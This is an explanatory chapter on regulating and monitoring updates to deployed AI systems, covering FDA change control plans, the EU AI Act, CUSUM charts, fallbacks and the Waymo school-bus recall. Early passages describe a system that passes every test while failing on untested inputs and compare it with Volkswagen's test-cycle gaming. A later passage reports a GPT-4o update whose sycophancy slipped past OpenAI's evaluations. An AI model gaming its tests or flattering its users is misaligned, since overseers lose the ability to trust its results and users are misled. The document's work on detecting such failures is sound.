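| 2 | 0 to 2 | 100% correct | 3 and above |
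| 3 | 0 to 3 | 100% correct | 4 and above |

If each update repairs one more input just as the testers add it to their list, the system passes every test at every stage but always fails on the next input to be added. Testers who see only these results cannot tell it from a system that never fails. Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to every method that checks a finite number of inputs, chosen by a fixed rule, and accepts the system if all the outputs are right.

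The proof is correct, but it shows only that such a system is possible. The author does not claim that one is likely to arise by accident. The proof contains no probabilities, so it gives no reason to think that an alarm with a perfect record is probably dangerous, or that more testing leaves the risk unchanged.

The proof also depends on knowing the tests in advance, because the failures have to lie where the testers will not look. If the testers instead wait until a version is final and then draw cases at random from real use, a version that fails in 1 of 100 real cases has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 tests. Its failures can escape notice for long only if they are rare in use. The proof counts a single wrong output among infinitely many inputs as a violation, even if nobody ever enters that input, whereas a failure rate measures how often failures happen.

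Volkswagen's engineers designed cars to pollute less in the laboratory test cycle than outside it. An AI developer can create a similar gap between test results and performance in use without meaning to deceive anyone, by adding every patient the system missed to the training data after each update and then testing the next version on the same patients.

The preprint also proves that no single procedure can determine, for every possible self-rewriting system, whether the next version will still be safe. But engineers can prove a property of one particular version, as the tools in VNN-COMP do for small networks.

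The preprint's simpler result, which matters more in practice, is that if a new version goes into use before testers finish checking it, people depend on it without any evidence about it. The alarm's maker can avoid this by keeping the old version on the wards until the new one has passed. This doesn't work for an alarm that learns from every patient, because the model has already changed by the time the testers finish.

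## Rules for approving changes in advance

A maker that tests every new version of the hospital alarm may still have to wait for an outside assessor to approve each one. If each review takes six months, the wards always run a version that is at least six months old. Some regulators therefore approve a range of future changes in advance, together with the procedure for testing them. The maker can then release any update that stays within the range and passes the tests, without a new application.

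The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed scheme for approving changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the scheme is needed because FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so later changes generally require a further application. FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA's guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes.

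### The three parts of a US plan

**Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each change it intends to make. FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version or one adapted to its own patients. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting the same signal from another make of sensor, and improving the model for a patient group for which the manufacturer previously had too little data.

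The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update for each change. The manufacturer sets the acceptance limits before it has any results. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, to guard against bio-creep, in which small losses in performance add up over successive updates.

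In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, of each change and then of all the changes together. Suppose a plan for the hospital alarm allows both a retrained model and a new brand of oxygen sensor. Each change may be harmless alone, but a model retrained on the old sensor's readings could make errors on readings from the new one.

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that has an authorised plan must follow that plan. If the manufacturer departs from it, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and FDA can seek to have it seized. The plan should state that if an update fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it will record the failure and not release the update.

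Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks an update. If the manufacturer finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a server crash during the test, it may test again. This is reasonable, but it gives manufacturers a reason to look for such causes after every bad result. As with repeated runs of 2,995 tests, each retest makes a weak version more likely to pass eventually.

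### What falls outside a plan

Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended purpose. In general, they must also keep its *indications for use*, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples, similar to the hospital alarm, is software that sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the detection rate stays within a set margin of the original version's. If a retrained version meets these conditions, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

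Improvements, as well as deteriorations, can fall outside a plan. Suppose a retrained version detects instability as well as before and can also predict it. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

The table gives three more of FDA's hypothetical examples.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change outside the plan |
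|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | It uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives its analysis directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition | The manufacturer does the same retraining but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
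| Software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | It finds more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | It also looks for collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example shows that permission covers the procedure as well as the change. The manufacturer retrained the model as planned but could not obtain the reference standard (the agreed correct answers) in the way it had promised, so the limits in the plan no longer applied to the measurement FDA had approved.

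The law also limits how far unreviewed changes can spread to other products. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version that FDA reviewed, not a later version released under the plan. But when the first manufacturer next applies for a change outside its plan, FDA asks for a summary of the updates already made and does not intend to review them again. Once FDA clears the application, competitors may compare their products with the updated version.

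### A plan for the hospital alarm

The table sets out a short plan for the hospital alarm. All the figures are invented, and a real plan would be much longer.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the same type of model on newer records, with the same inputs and for the same wards, to reduce false alarms |
| Frequency | At most two updates a year for two years; every hospital gets the same version |
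| Changes not covered | New inputs, use on children's wards, a different score limit for messages, claims of earlier warning |
| Main risks | The new model may miss more patients in one group; nurses may respond differently when messages become rarer |
| Test data | 2,500 deteriorating patients and a larger number of stable ones, from at least three hospitals that supplied no training data, all admitted after retraining ends; the maker uses each set for one update only |
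| Limits on missed patients | With 95 per cent confidence, the new version flags at most 1 percentage point fewer deteriorating patients than the original, and at most 1 point fewer than the version in use; for patients aged 80 or over, at most 5 points fewer than the original |
| Other limits | With 95 per cent confidence, fewer false alarms than the version in use; on two trial wards, nurses answer messages at least as quickly as before |
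| If a test fails | Record the failure and keep the version in use |
| Rollback | Keep the previous version on every hospital's server, and restore it everywhere if the new one misses more than 24 of the first 200 deteriorating patients |

The figure of 2,500 patients comes from the earlier calculation for a margin of one percentage point. Collecting that many takes about seven weeks, so two updates a year are feasible. The limit for older patients is looser because only about 400 of the 2,500 would be 80 or over.

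The rollback rule has to allow for chance variation in the number of missed patients. The original version missed 8 per cent of patients, or 16 in 200 on average. An equally good new version would trigger a rollback about 2 per cent of the time, while one that misses twice as many patients would trigger it about 93 per cent of the time.

FDA asks manufacturers to consider rollback but does not make it a fixed requirement. Restoring an earlier version of the alarm is easy as long as the rest of the system stays the same. If the hospital has meanwhile adjusted other software to the new scores, returning to the old scores can cause further errors.

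### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the scheme. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 43 of the 794 devices they found (5.4 per cent) had a plan. Dabek and colleagues see the low number as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and conclude that manufacturers face barriers not yet identified.

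The researchers also checked what the public can learn about the 43 plans:

| Information available | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The public versions of more than a quarter of the plans therefore omit at least one of these elements. The full versions that FDA reviewed may contain them, since manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from the public. But the percentages show only whether an element is reported. To judge whether an update could harm its patients, a hospital also needs to know how many more patients a new version may miss and still pass.

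Nurses and doctors may also overlook a change. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70 per cent announced updates in the labelling or instructions for use, and only 33 per cent did so through a notice in the software itself. Just over half used two or more methods.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same limits as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom it clears). The manufacturer tested the new version on a locked set of patients absent from the training data and checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version in any subgroup examined.

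Bio-creep is a gradual loss of performance over a series of approved changes. Holding each change to the original limits prevents it in overall accuracy, but accuracy within a subgroup can still decline this way if it is compared only with the previous version's.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no separate procedure for approving a plan. Instead, it exempts planned changes from the definition of a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in use is substantial if both of these conditions hold:

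- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or modifies the intended purpose covered by that assessment.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A customer who makes such a modification becomes the provider of the modified system. A hospital that substantially modified its alarm would therefore take on the duties of a manufacturer.

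Article 43(4) also contains an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The exception does not mention systems that people retrain, so their provider would have to rely on the definition of a substantial modification and show that it had foreseen or planned the retraining.

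The idea comes from older EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding guide to that law from 2022, gives three criteria, which CERRE summarises. A modified product counts as a new one if:

1. its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen; and
3. someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

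The guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

The *Blue Guide*'s second criterion is narrower than the Act's definition. An unplanned update that made the alarm more accurate for every group of patients and created no new hazard would not meet that criterion. Under the Act, the provider would still have to consider whether the update "affects" compliance, because the Act's definition does not require an increase in risk.

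CERRE notes that if a provider runs an A/B test that gives some users of a high-risk system a new version, the test could count either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. If it counts as use, the provider might need a new assessment before the test begins.

### Four changes to a recruitment tool

CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with a retailer that buys a program for screening job applications, which the vendor has assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer's human resources department also used it to decide on promotions, fed it attendance records and added analysis of applicants' videos, the change would probably be substantial. CERRE then describes four smaller changes without deciding whether they are substantial. The table shows how the criteria would apply.

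| Change | Effect on purpose or compliance | Effect on risk | No new assessment needed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the program for all its vacancies | The purpose is wider than the one the vendor assessed | Probably higher, since nobody has tested how well it ranks accountants or managers | The initial assessment covered these jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | The purpose stays the same, but accuracy may shift between groups | Higher for any group that the program now wrongly rejects more often | The vendor planned the retraining, and the results stay within its limits for each group |
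| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | The purpose stays the same, but accuracy and fairness may change | Depends on the settings | The vendor assessed the range of settings that the retailer can choose |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | The purpose stays the same, but accuracy changes significantly | Unknown until the vendor tests the new model | The vendor planned the replacement, and the new model meets limits set in advance |

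The *Blue Guide*'s third criterion makes no difference here, because the retailer uses the changed program in every case.

CERRE considers it ambiguous whether using the program more widely is a substantial change. It looks like one on a plain reading, because the vendor assessed the program only for entry-level shop jobs. But the program still evaluates job applicants, a use listed in Annex III, and nobody has said how far a purpose can expand within one listed use before the change becomes substantial.

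The vendor cannot argue that it foresaw every combination of scoring weights just because its program lets customers adjust them. Five weights with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations. The vendor could test the most extreme ones and a random sample of the rest, or allow fewer settings.

Replacing the underlying model is the hardest change to plan for. The exception for learning systems probably does not apply, because the change does not come from the program learning while in use. The vendor would need to show that it had planned the replacement, and merely stating that it may switch to newer models would hardly be enough. The vendor cannot test a model that does not yet exist, but it can specify in advance which tests any successor must pass, much as a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) does.

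### How much detail a provider must give

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe future changes, and calls the FDA plan the most developed model available. According to CERRE, how broad to make the initial assessment is a strategic choice for providers, because a broad one spares them and their customers later assessments.

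The danger of an overly broad description depends on who reviews it. The FDA examines a US plan before the manufacturer can use it, and in the EU a notified body would review the hospital alarm's documentation. But the vendor of the recruitment program assesses itself, so it can write the range of permitted changes, judge that range acceptable and later decide that an update falls within it. The first outsider to read the description might be an authority investigating a complaint.

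The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to its list of planned guidance, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. It suggests that they include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as the existing EU guidance on medical device software does. It also points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, in which the question is whether a software update creates new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.

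CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the definition, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Companies that would benefit, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, are among the members that supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared. But CERRE also proposes checking periodically whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. For the recruitment program, the vendor could run the original and current versions on the same applications each year and compare the shortlists.

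### Software updates for vehicles

Under UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to new cars, an approval authority first examines the manufacturer's system for managing software updates and certifies it for up to three years. The manufacturer must then determine whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, such as the brakes or the steering. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. Other updates need no further approval.

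The authority therefore trusts the manufacturer to classify updates but still decides on those that affect the approval. Under a PCCP, the manufacturer can release even a significant update without first showing FDA the results, as long as the plan covers it.

The regulation also requires a vehicle to restore the previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted. This protects against a faulty installation, but not against new software that installs correctly and then makes the vehicle brake too late. The hospital alarm's rollback rule is meant to catch that kind of failure.

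### When nobody can predict what the system will learn

All these rules are easiest to apply when the maker knows what will change. They are harder to apply to an alarm that learns from every patient, because its maker knows that the model will change but not how. It is therefore unclear whether the maker has "foreseen" the result.

On a strict reading, a provider foresees a change only if it can predict the new behaviour. The exception in Article 43(4) would then cover hardly any learning systems, although the legislators wrote it for them. On a generous reading, it is enough for the provider to foresee that the system will learn and to set limits on its performance. CERRE comes close to this view, accepting performance changes that the provider anticipated and assessed if they stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

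The generous reading works only if the limits cover the relevant hazards. Suppose the alarm must flag at least 90 per cent of deteriorating patients. Out of 1,000 such patients, it flags 920, including 18 of the 20 who are on dialysis. After further learning, it flags none of the dialysis patients but still flags the other 902. That is 90.2 per cent, so the alarm remains within its limit. The provider foresaw a change in the overall rate, but not that the alarm would miss every dialysis patient.

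A more defensible reading lies between the two. The provider must identify the ways in which learning could cause harm and set a limit for each, but it need not predict what the model will learn. For the alarm, this means setting separate limits for the groups of patients most at risk. If a change affects safety and no limit covers it, the provider has not foreseen it, even if every measured figure is still acceptable.

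The provider must also be able to find out what changed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts during use cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace the drift. The same reasoning applies to the alarm, because without a record of its successive versions, the maker cannot establish when it began to ignore dialysis patients or which version to restore.

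In the US, the FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but it warns that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. One way to do this is to let the model learn continuously on a separate computer while hospital wards use a fixed copy. The manufacturer tests the learning model twice a year and replaces the copy only if the new version passes. Patients benefit from the learning later, but only tested versions decide whether a nurse gets a message.

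### Approving a procedure without seeing its results

The main objection to approval in advance is that the assessor approves a method without seeing what it produces. The maker, which has a commercial interest in releasing the update, collects the test data, runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. A US manufacturer keeps the evidence it would otherwise have submitted to FDA in its own records, and an inspector might not read it until after patients have been exposed to the change.

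Supporters can reply that the limits, the tests and the rollback rule bound the risk. Suppose a bad update of the hospital alarm passes its tests because the wards differ from the test hospitals, and the alarm misses 16 per cent of deteriorating patients instead of 8. Among the first 200 such patients, it misses about 16 more than the old version would have. If the other controls catch 80 per cent of these 16 and 40 per cent of the rest come to serious harm, as in the earlier example, the update seriously harms about one more patient before the rollback.

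Waiting for a review can also harm patients. Suppose an update would lower the miss rate from 8 to 6 per cent, and the assessor takes six months to approve it. At 50 deteriorating patients a day, the old version misses about 180 patients whom the update would have flagged. On the same assumptions, about 14 of them are seriously harmed.

These figures favour approval in advance, but they depend on the maker noticing the failures. The alarm's maker can count missed patients because their deterioration eventually becomes obvious. The vendor of the recruitment program cannot count wrongly rejected applicants, because an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The vendor can monitor how many people from each group the program shortlists, but it cannot base a rollback rule on wrongful rejections. It therefore needs stricter limits before release than the alarm's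 maker does.

The reply is also weak against hazards that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in the company's release evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy, and OpenAI restored the old version only after users complained. An assessor who had approved OpenAI's procedure in advance would probably have approved one without a test for sycophancy. An assessor who tried the new version might at least have felt that its behaviour was slightly off, as some of OpenAI's own testers did, though they did not identify the sycophancy.

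An assessor could reduce this weakness without reviewing every update. It could require the maker to submit all test results with each new version, test a random selection of updates itself, and have the plan expire after two years. The maker of the hospital alarm could still release four updates without waiting for a review, but it would know that the assessor might check any of them.

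## Testing that continues while the system is in use

Even when an update to the hospital alarm has passed every test, the first evidence of how it works on the wards comes from its use there. This evidence reflects the current version, the current patients and how nurses actually respond, so it requires fewer assumptions than a test before release. But it arrives late, because the hospital can count a missed patient only after the alarm has failed to identify that patient.

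*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Developers can resolve the remaining uncertainty about a driverless car only by putting many cars on the road, but they cannot justify doing so while they are this uncertain. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) contrasts the view that monitoring repeats the original validation over time with the view that it should also keep people's exposure to a faulty model as low as possible. A hospital that takes the second view will accept a rougher estimate if it comes sooner.

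### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them. A hospital can look for drift in three kinds of data.

| Data | Example for the hospital alarm | Available | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients aged 80 or over; share of blood pressure readings missing | The same day | A new illness that makes patients with mild readings deteriorate |
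| Outputs | Messages per 100 patients | The same day | More false alarms and fewer correct ones, in equal numbers |
| Outcomes | Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged in time | Days or weeks later | Patients who move to another hospital, or whom treatment saves |

Changes in the model's inputs and outputs give early warnings, but only outcomes show how many patients it misses and whether it has become worse. For example, if the hospital buys monitors that record the pulse more precisely, the inputs change, but the model may work as well as before.

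### A cumulative sum chart

Weekly counts of missed patients rise and fall by chance. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they are too large to put down to chance. Suppose a hospital has 50 deteriorating patients a week and the model normally misses 8 per cent of them, or 4. The hospital wants to know if this number doubles. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a reference value between the normal count and the worrying one, here 6.
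2. Each week, add the number of missed patients to a running total and subtract 6.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero, so that a long good record cannot offset a later decline.
4. Investigate when the total reaches a limit, here also 6.

In symbols, where *x* is the number of missed patients in week *t* and *S* is the running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 6)

| Week | Missed patients | Running total |
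|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6: investigate |

No single week here proves that the model has changed. Even with an unchanged model, nine missed patients in a week, as in week 5, would occur by chance about once in 60 weeks. Three bad weeks in a row are much less likely to occur by chance.

The next table shows how long this chart takes on average to reach its limit if it starts at zero and the patients' outcomes are independent.

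| True miss rate | Average time to reach the limit | Additional patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (no change) | 12 years | None |
| 12% | 13 weeks | 26 |
| 16% | 3.6 weeks | 14 |

The smaller deterioration harms more patients because it takes much longer to notice. A lower limit would shorten the delay but cause more needless investigations, and staff who keep finding nothing may stop taking the chart seriously.

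### When the harm is rare

The delay grows as the harm becomes rarer. Suppose a group of hospitals uses the alarm for 500 cases a day, and the alarm and its controls together fail dangerously in 1 case in 10,000. On average, that is one dangerous failure every 20 days, or one every 6.7 days if the rate triples.

In the 20 days after the change, the hospitals can expect three dangerous failures instead of one. But at the old rate, three or more would occur by chance in 8 per cent of 20-day periods. If the hospitals count for 60 days and treat seven or more failures as a sign of change, they have a 79 per cent chance of detecting a tripled rate, and a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed. By the end of a 60-day count at the tripled rate, they can expect nine failures, six more than at the old rate. These figures assume that the count starts on the day of the change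 and that somebody recognises every failure. For a failure rate of 1 in a million, the same comparison would take about 16 years.

Pooling data from more hospitals shortens the wait. Hospitals can also count a more frequent event that comes before the harm, such as the model missing a patient whom a nurse then catches. But this count can give false reassurance if a later safeguard weakens. If the nurses stop their reviews, for example, more patients come to harm even though the model misses no more than before.

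### Outcomes that treatment prevents

A model can appear less accurate when staff act on its correct predictions and prevent the predicted outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to need intensive care, and 60 of them would go there without extra treatment. Nurses respond and keep 30 of the 60 out, so the records show 30 correct alarms and 70 false ones. A year later, the model flags a similar group, but the nurses respond faster and keep 45 out, so the records show only 15 correct alarms. The share of alarms recorded as correct has halved, although the model has not changed.

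Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call this problem *confounding medical interventions*. Calculating a miss rate or an AUROC only from patients who received no extra treatment avoids outcomes that treatment has altered, but the result is biased. Staff tend to treat the patients with high scores, so the untreated ones mostly have low scores.

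Feng and colleagues instead compare untreated patients who have the same score. If 30 per cent of untreated patients with a score of 0.3 used to deteriorate and 45 per cent do now, the model has started to understate their risk. This comparison works if staff choose whom to treat using only the score and other recorded facts that the analysis accounts for.

It can also work if staff notice things that the records leave out. Suppose nurses always pick out some of the sickest patients at each score for treatment, so that the deterioration rate among untreated patients is five percentage points below the average. If the average rises from 30 to 45 per cent, the hospital sees a rise from 25 to 40 per cent, which is still the correct increase of 15 points. But if the nurses get better at picking out these patients, the rate among the untreated may hardly rise, and the chart will miss the change.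 Feng and colleagues point to a sepsis warning system whose users' responses depended on their earlier experience with it, so trust in a model probably changes over time.

Feng and colleagues built a CUSUM chart for such data. It allows for uncertainty about the model's original performance and recalculates its limits as new patients arrive. They tested it on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. For a fixed version of the model, the chart signalled a change during the COVID-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version adapted, and its predicted risks continued to match patients' outcomes. They also warn against using the same patients both to retrain the model and to monitor it.

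The same difficulty arises when a driverless car's safety monitor brakes. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts can take the data from just before the car braked and simulate what would have happened if it hadn't. The answer depends on the simulation, including its assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

### Shadow running

A maker can collect some evidence from real conditions before anyone depends on a new version. In *shadow running*, the new version runs silently, as the sepsis model did at Mass General Brigham, while staff keep using the old one. If the two versions of the alarm score 10,000 patients and disagree about 150, doctors can focus their review on those 150.

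The old version still influences what happens, however. If it flags a patient and a nurse intervenes, the hospital may never learn whether the new version was right not to flag that patient. The limitation is greater for a car, because once the car turns right where the new software would have turned left, its sensors no longer show the road the new software would have taken.

Shadow running also cannot show how much good the new version will do. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) makes this point about alerts evaluated at one fixed time. The alerts can prevent at most as many bad outcomes as there are correct alerts, and they may prevent far fewer.

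### Staged deployment

People have to start relying on a system at some point, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini studied how safe operation at one stage can justify the next limited extension of its deployment, which they call *confidence bootstrapping*. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), they regard the practice as inevitable because claims about very safe systems have a non-negligible chance of being wrong. Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, the assessor calculates a lower bound on the chance that the system will operate without a failure for a limited future period, and extends the deployment accordingly.

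A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the hospital alarm will practically never fail dangerously. If the assessor is wrong, the failure rate *p* could be anything. The alarm then serves 1,000 patients without a dangerous failure. The chance that it will also serve the next *n* patients without one is at least the lowest value, over all possible *p*, of

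(0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁺ⁿ) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰)

| Next stage | Lowest chance of no dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 more patients | 97.4% |
| 2,000 more patients | 96.0% |
| 9,000 more patients | 92.9% |

For a stage of 1,000 patients, the least favourable failure rate is about 1 in 1,400. Failures that rare could have escaped notice so far but are still likely enough to appear soon. The percentages depend on the size of the next stage relative to the number of patients so far, so after 10,000 patients without a failure, the next 10,000 would again have at least a 97.4 per cent chance of having none.

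The hospital has no record before the first stage, so the calculation supports only the original 90 per cent. It should therefore begin with one ward, where a bad alarm can harm the fewest people. If the alarm fails dangerously in 1 of 100 cases, a trial with 100 patients will probably reveal this after one or two failures, while a release to 10,000 patients at once could produce dozens of failures before the reports arrive.

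The bound holds only if each stage resembles the earlier ones. A thousand safe cases on surgical wards are weak evidence of safety on a geriatric ward, and if the system is updated between two stages, evidence from before the update may not apply to the new version.

### Rollback and fallback

If monitoring reveals a problem, the maker can roll the system back to the previous version. This works when the new version caused the problem, but if the patients have changed, the old version may do just as badly. A rollback also helps only future patients, and it may take weeks for a chart like the one above to show that one is necessary.

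A *fallback* acts within a single case. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Zheng and colleagues recommend for systems such as driverless cars and drones, a learned controller operates the system while a monitor checks it. When the monitor detects that a limit has been passed, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. Zhao and colleagues add that this simpler controller must be sufficient to avoid accidents.

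For the hospital alarm, the fallback could be the fixed threshold, with a lower limit on the breathing rate and a notice on the screen that no prediction is available. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, divide a safety monitor into guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. Applied to the alarm, these could be:

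- **Environment:** the patient is a child, and the maker tested the model only on adults.
- **Health:** no laboratory results have arrived for two hours.
- **Behaviour:** the model sends messages about more than half the patients on a ward.

None of these guards would catch the most serious hazard, a low score for a deteriorating patient whose readings look ordinary. So, as with any other control, the maker has to measure how often the monitor misses the model's real failures.

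Switching to a fallback can also create danger. A driverless car's simplest fallback is to stop, but stopping is the wrong response on a railway crossing. The monitor must trigger the fallback early enough for it to work.

### Waymo and the school buses

The robotaxi company Waymo recently had to repair a fault that it found while its cars were in use. All US states require drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on a two-lane road without a median. From September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the stop arm was still out.

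The company explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the older feature sometimes made a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus drive on, because the car wrongly registered that it was blocking the bus.

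| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the new release |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the event that the company later identifies as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Georgia |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction across the fleet in stages |
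| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 19 December | A bus camera in Austin, Texas, records another pass |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

The repair was finished eight weeks after the first known case. In its October document, NHTSA said the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Its engineers could find the fault before anyone was hurt because they were counting illegal passes, which are far more frequent than collisions with children.

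Some of the evidence came from outside the company. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded 19 passes by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. This is more than the 12 citations in the recall, and some of the passes may have had other causes.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, according to survey-based figures in Education Week (2026). Waymo's safety board considered human drivers' rates before it decided on the recall. But a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group encounters, and the recall filing does not give this for Waymo's cars.

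When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its corrections were sufficient and that it would not agree to Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Two weeks later, the Austin camera filmed a Waymo car driving past a bus as a child prepared to cross the street.

The January case involved a different weakness, the human fallback. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Talk1370's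 *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB was also looking into a pass on 25 March.

Most of the incidents that NHTSA is now reviewing happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for part of this period and a citation requires a camera or a police officer. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the inquiry is meant to establish the causes of the later incidents. The correction may have been incomplete, or may have removed one cause of illegal passes and left others. Testing only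 whether the cars still mistook themselves for an obstacle would not have shown whether they now waited for school buses.

A company can also limit how it uses a system until a correction is ready. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software again, in 3,791 vehicles, because cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) lists the permanent remedy as still under development, with restricted operation in the meantime.

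### Monitoring and reporting under the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. In CERRE's example of the hospital with four connected systems, this could reveal the effects of one vendor's update.

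The provider must write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. An alarm maker could put the CUSUM chart and its limits in this plan. The maker cannot do the monitoring alone, since the hospital holds the patients' records. Article 26 therefore requires users of a high-risk system to monitor it as well and, where relevant, to inform the provider.

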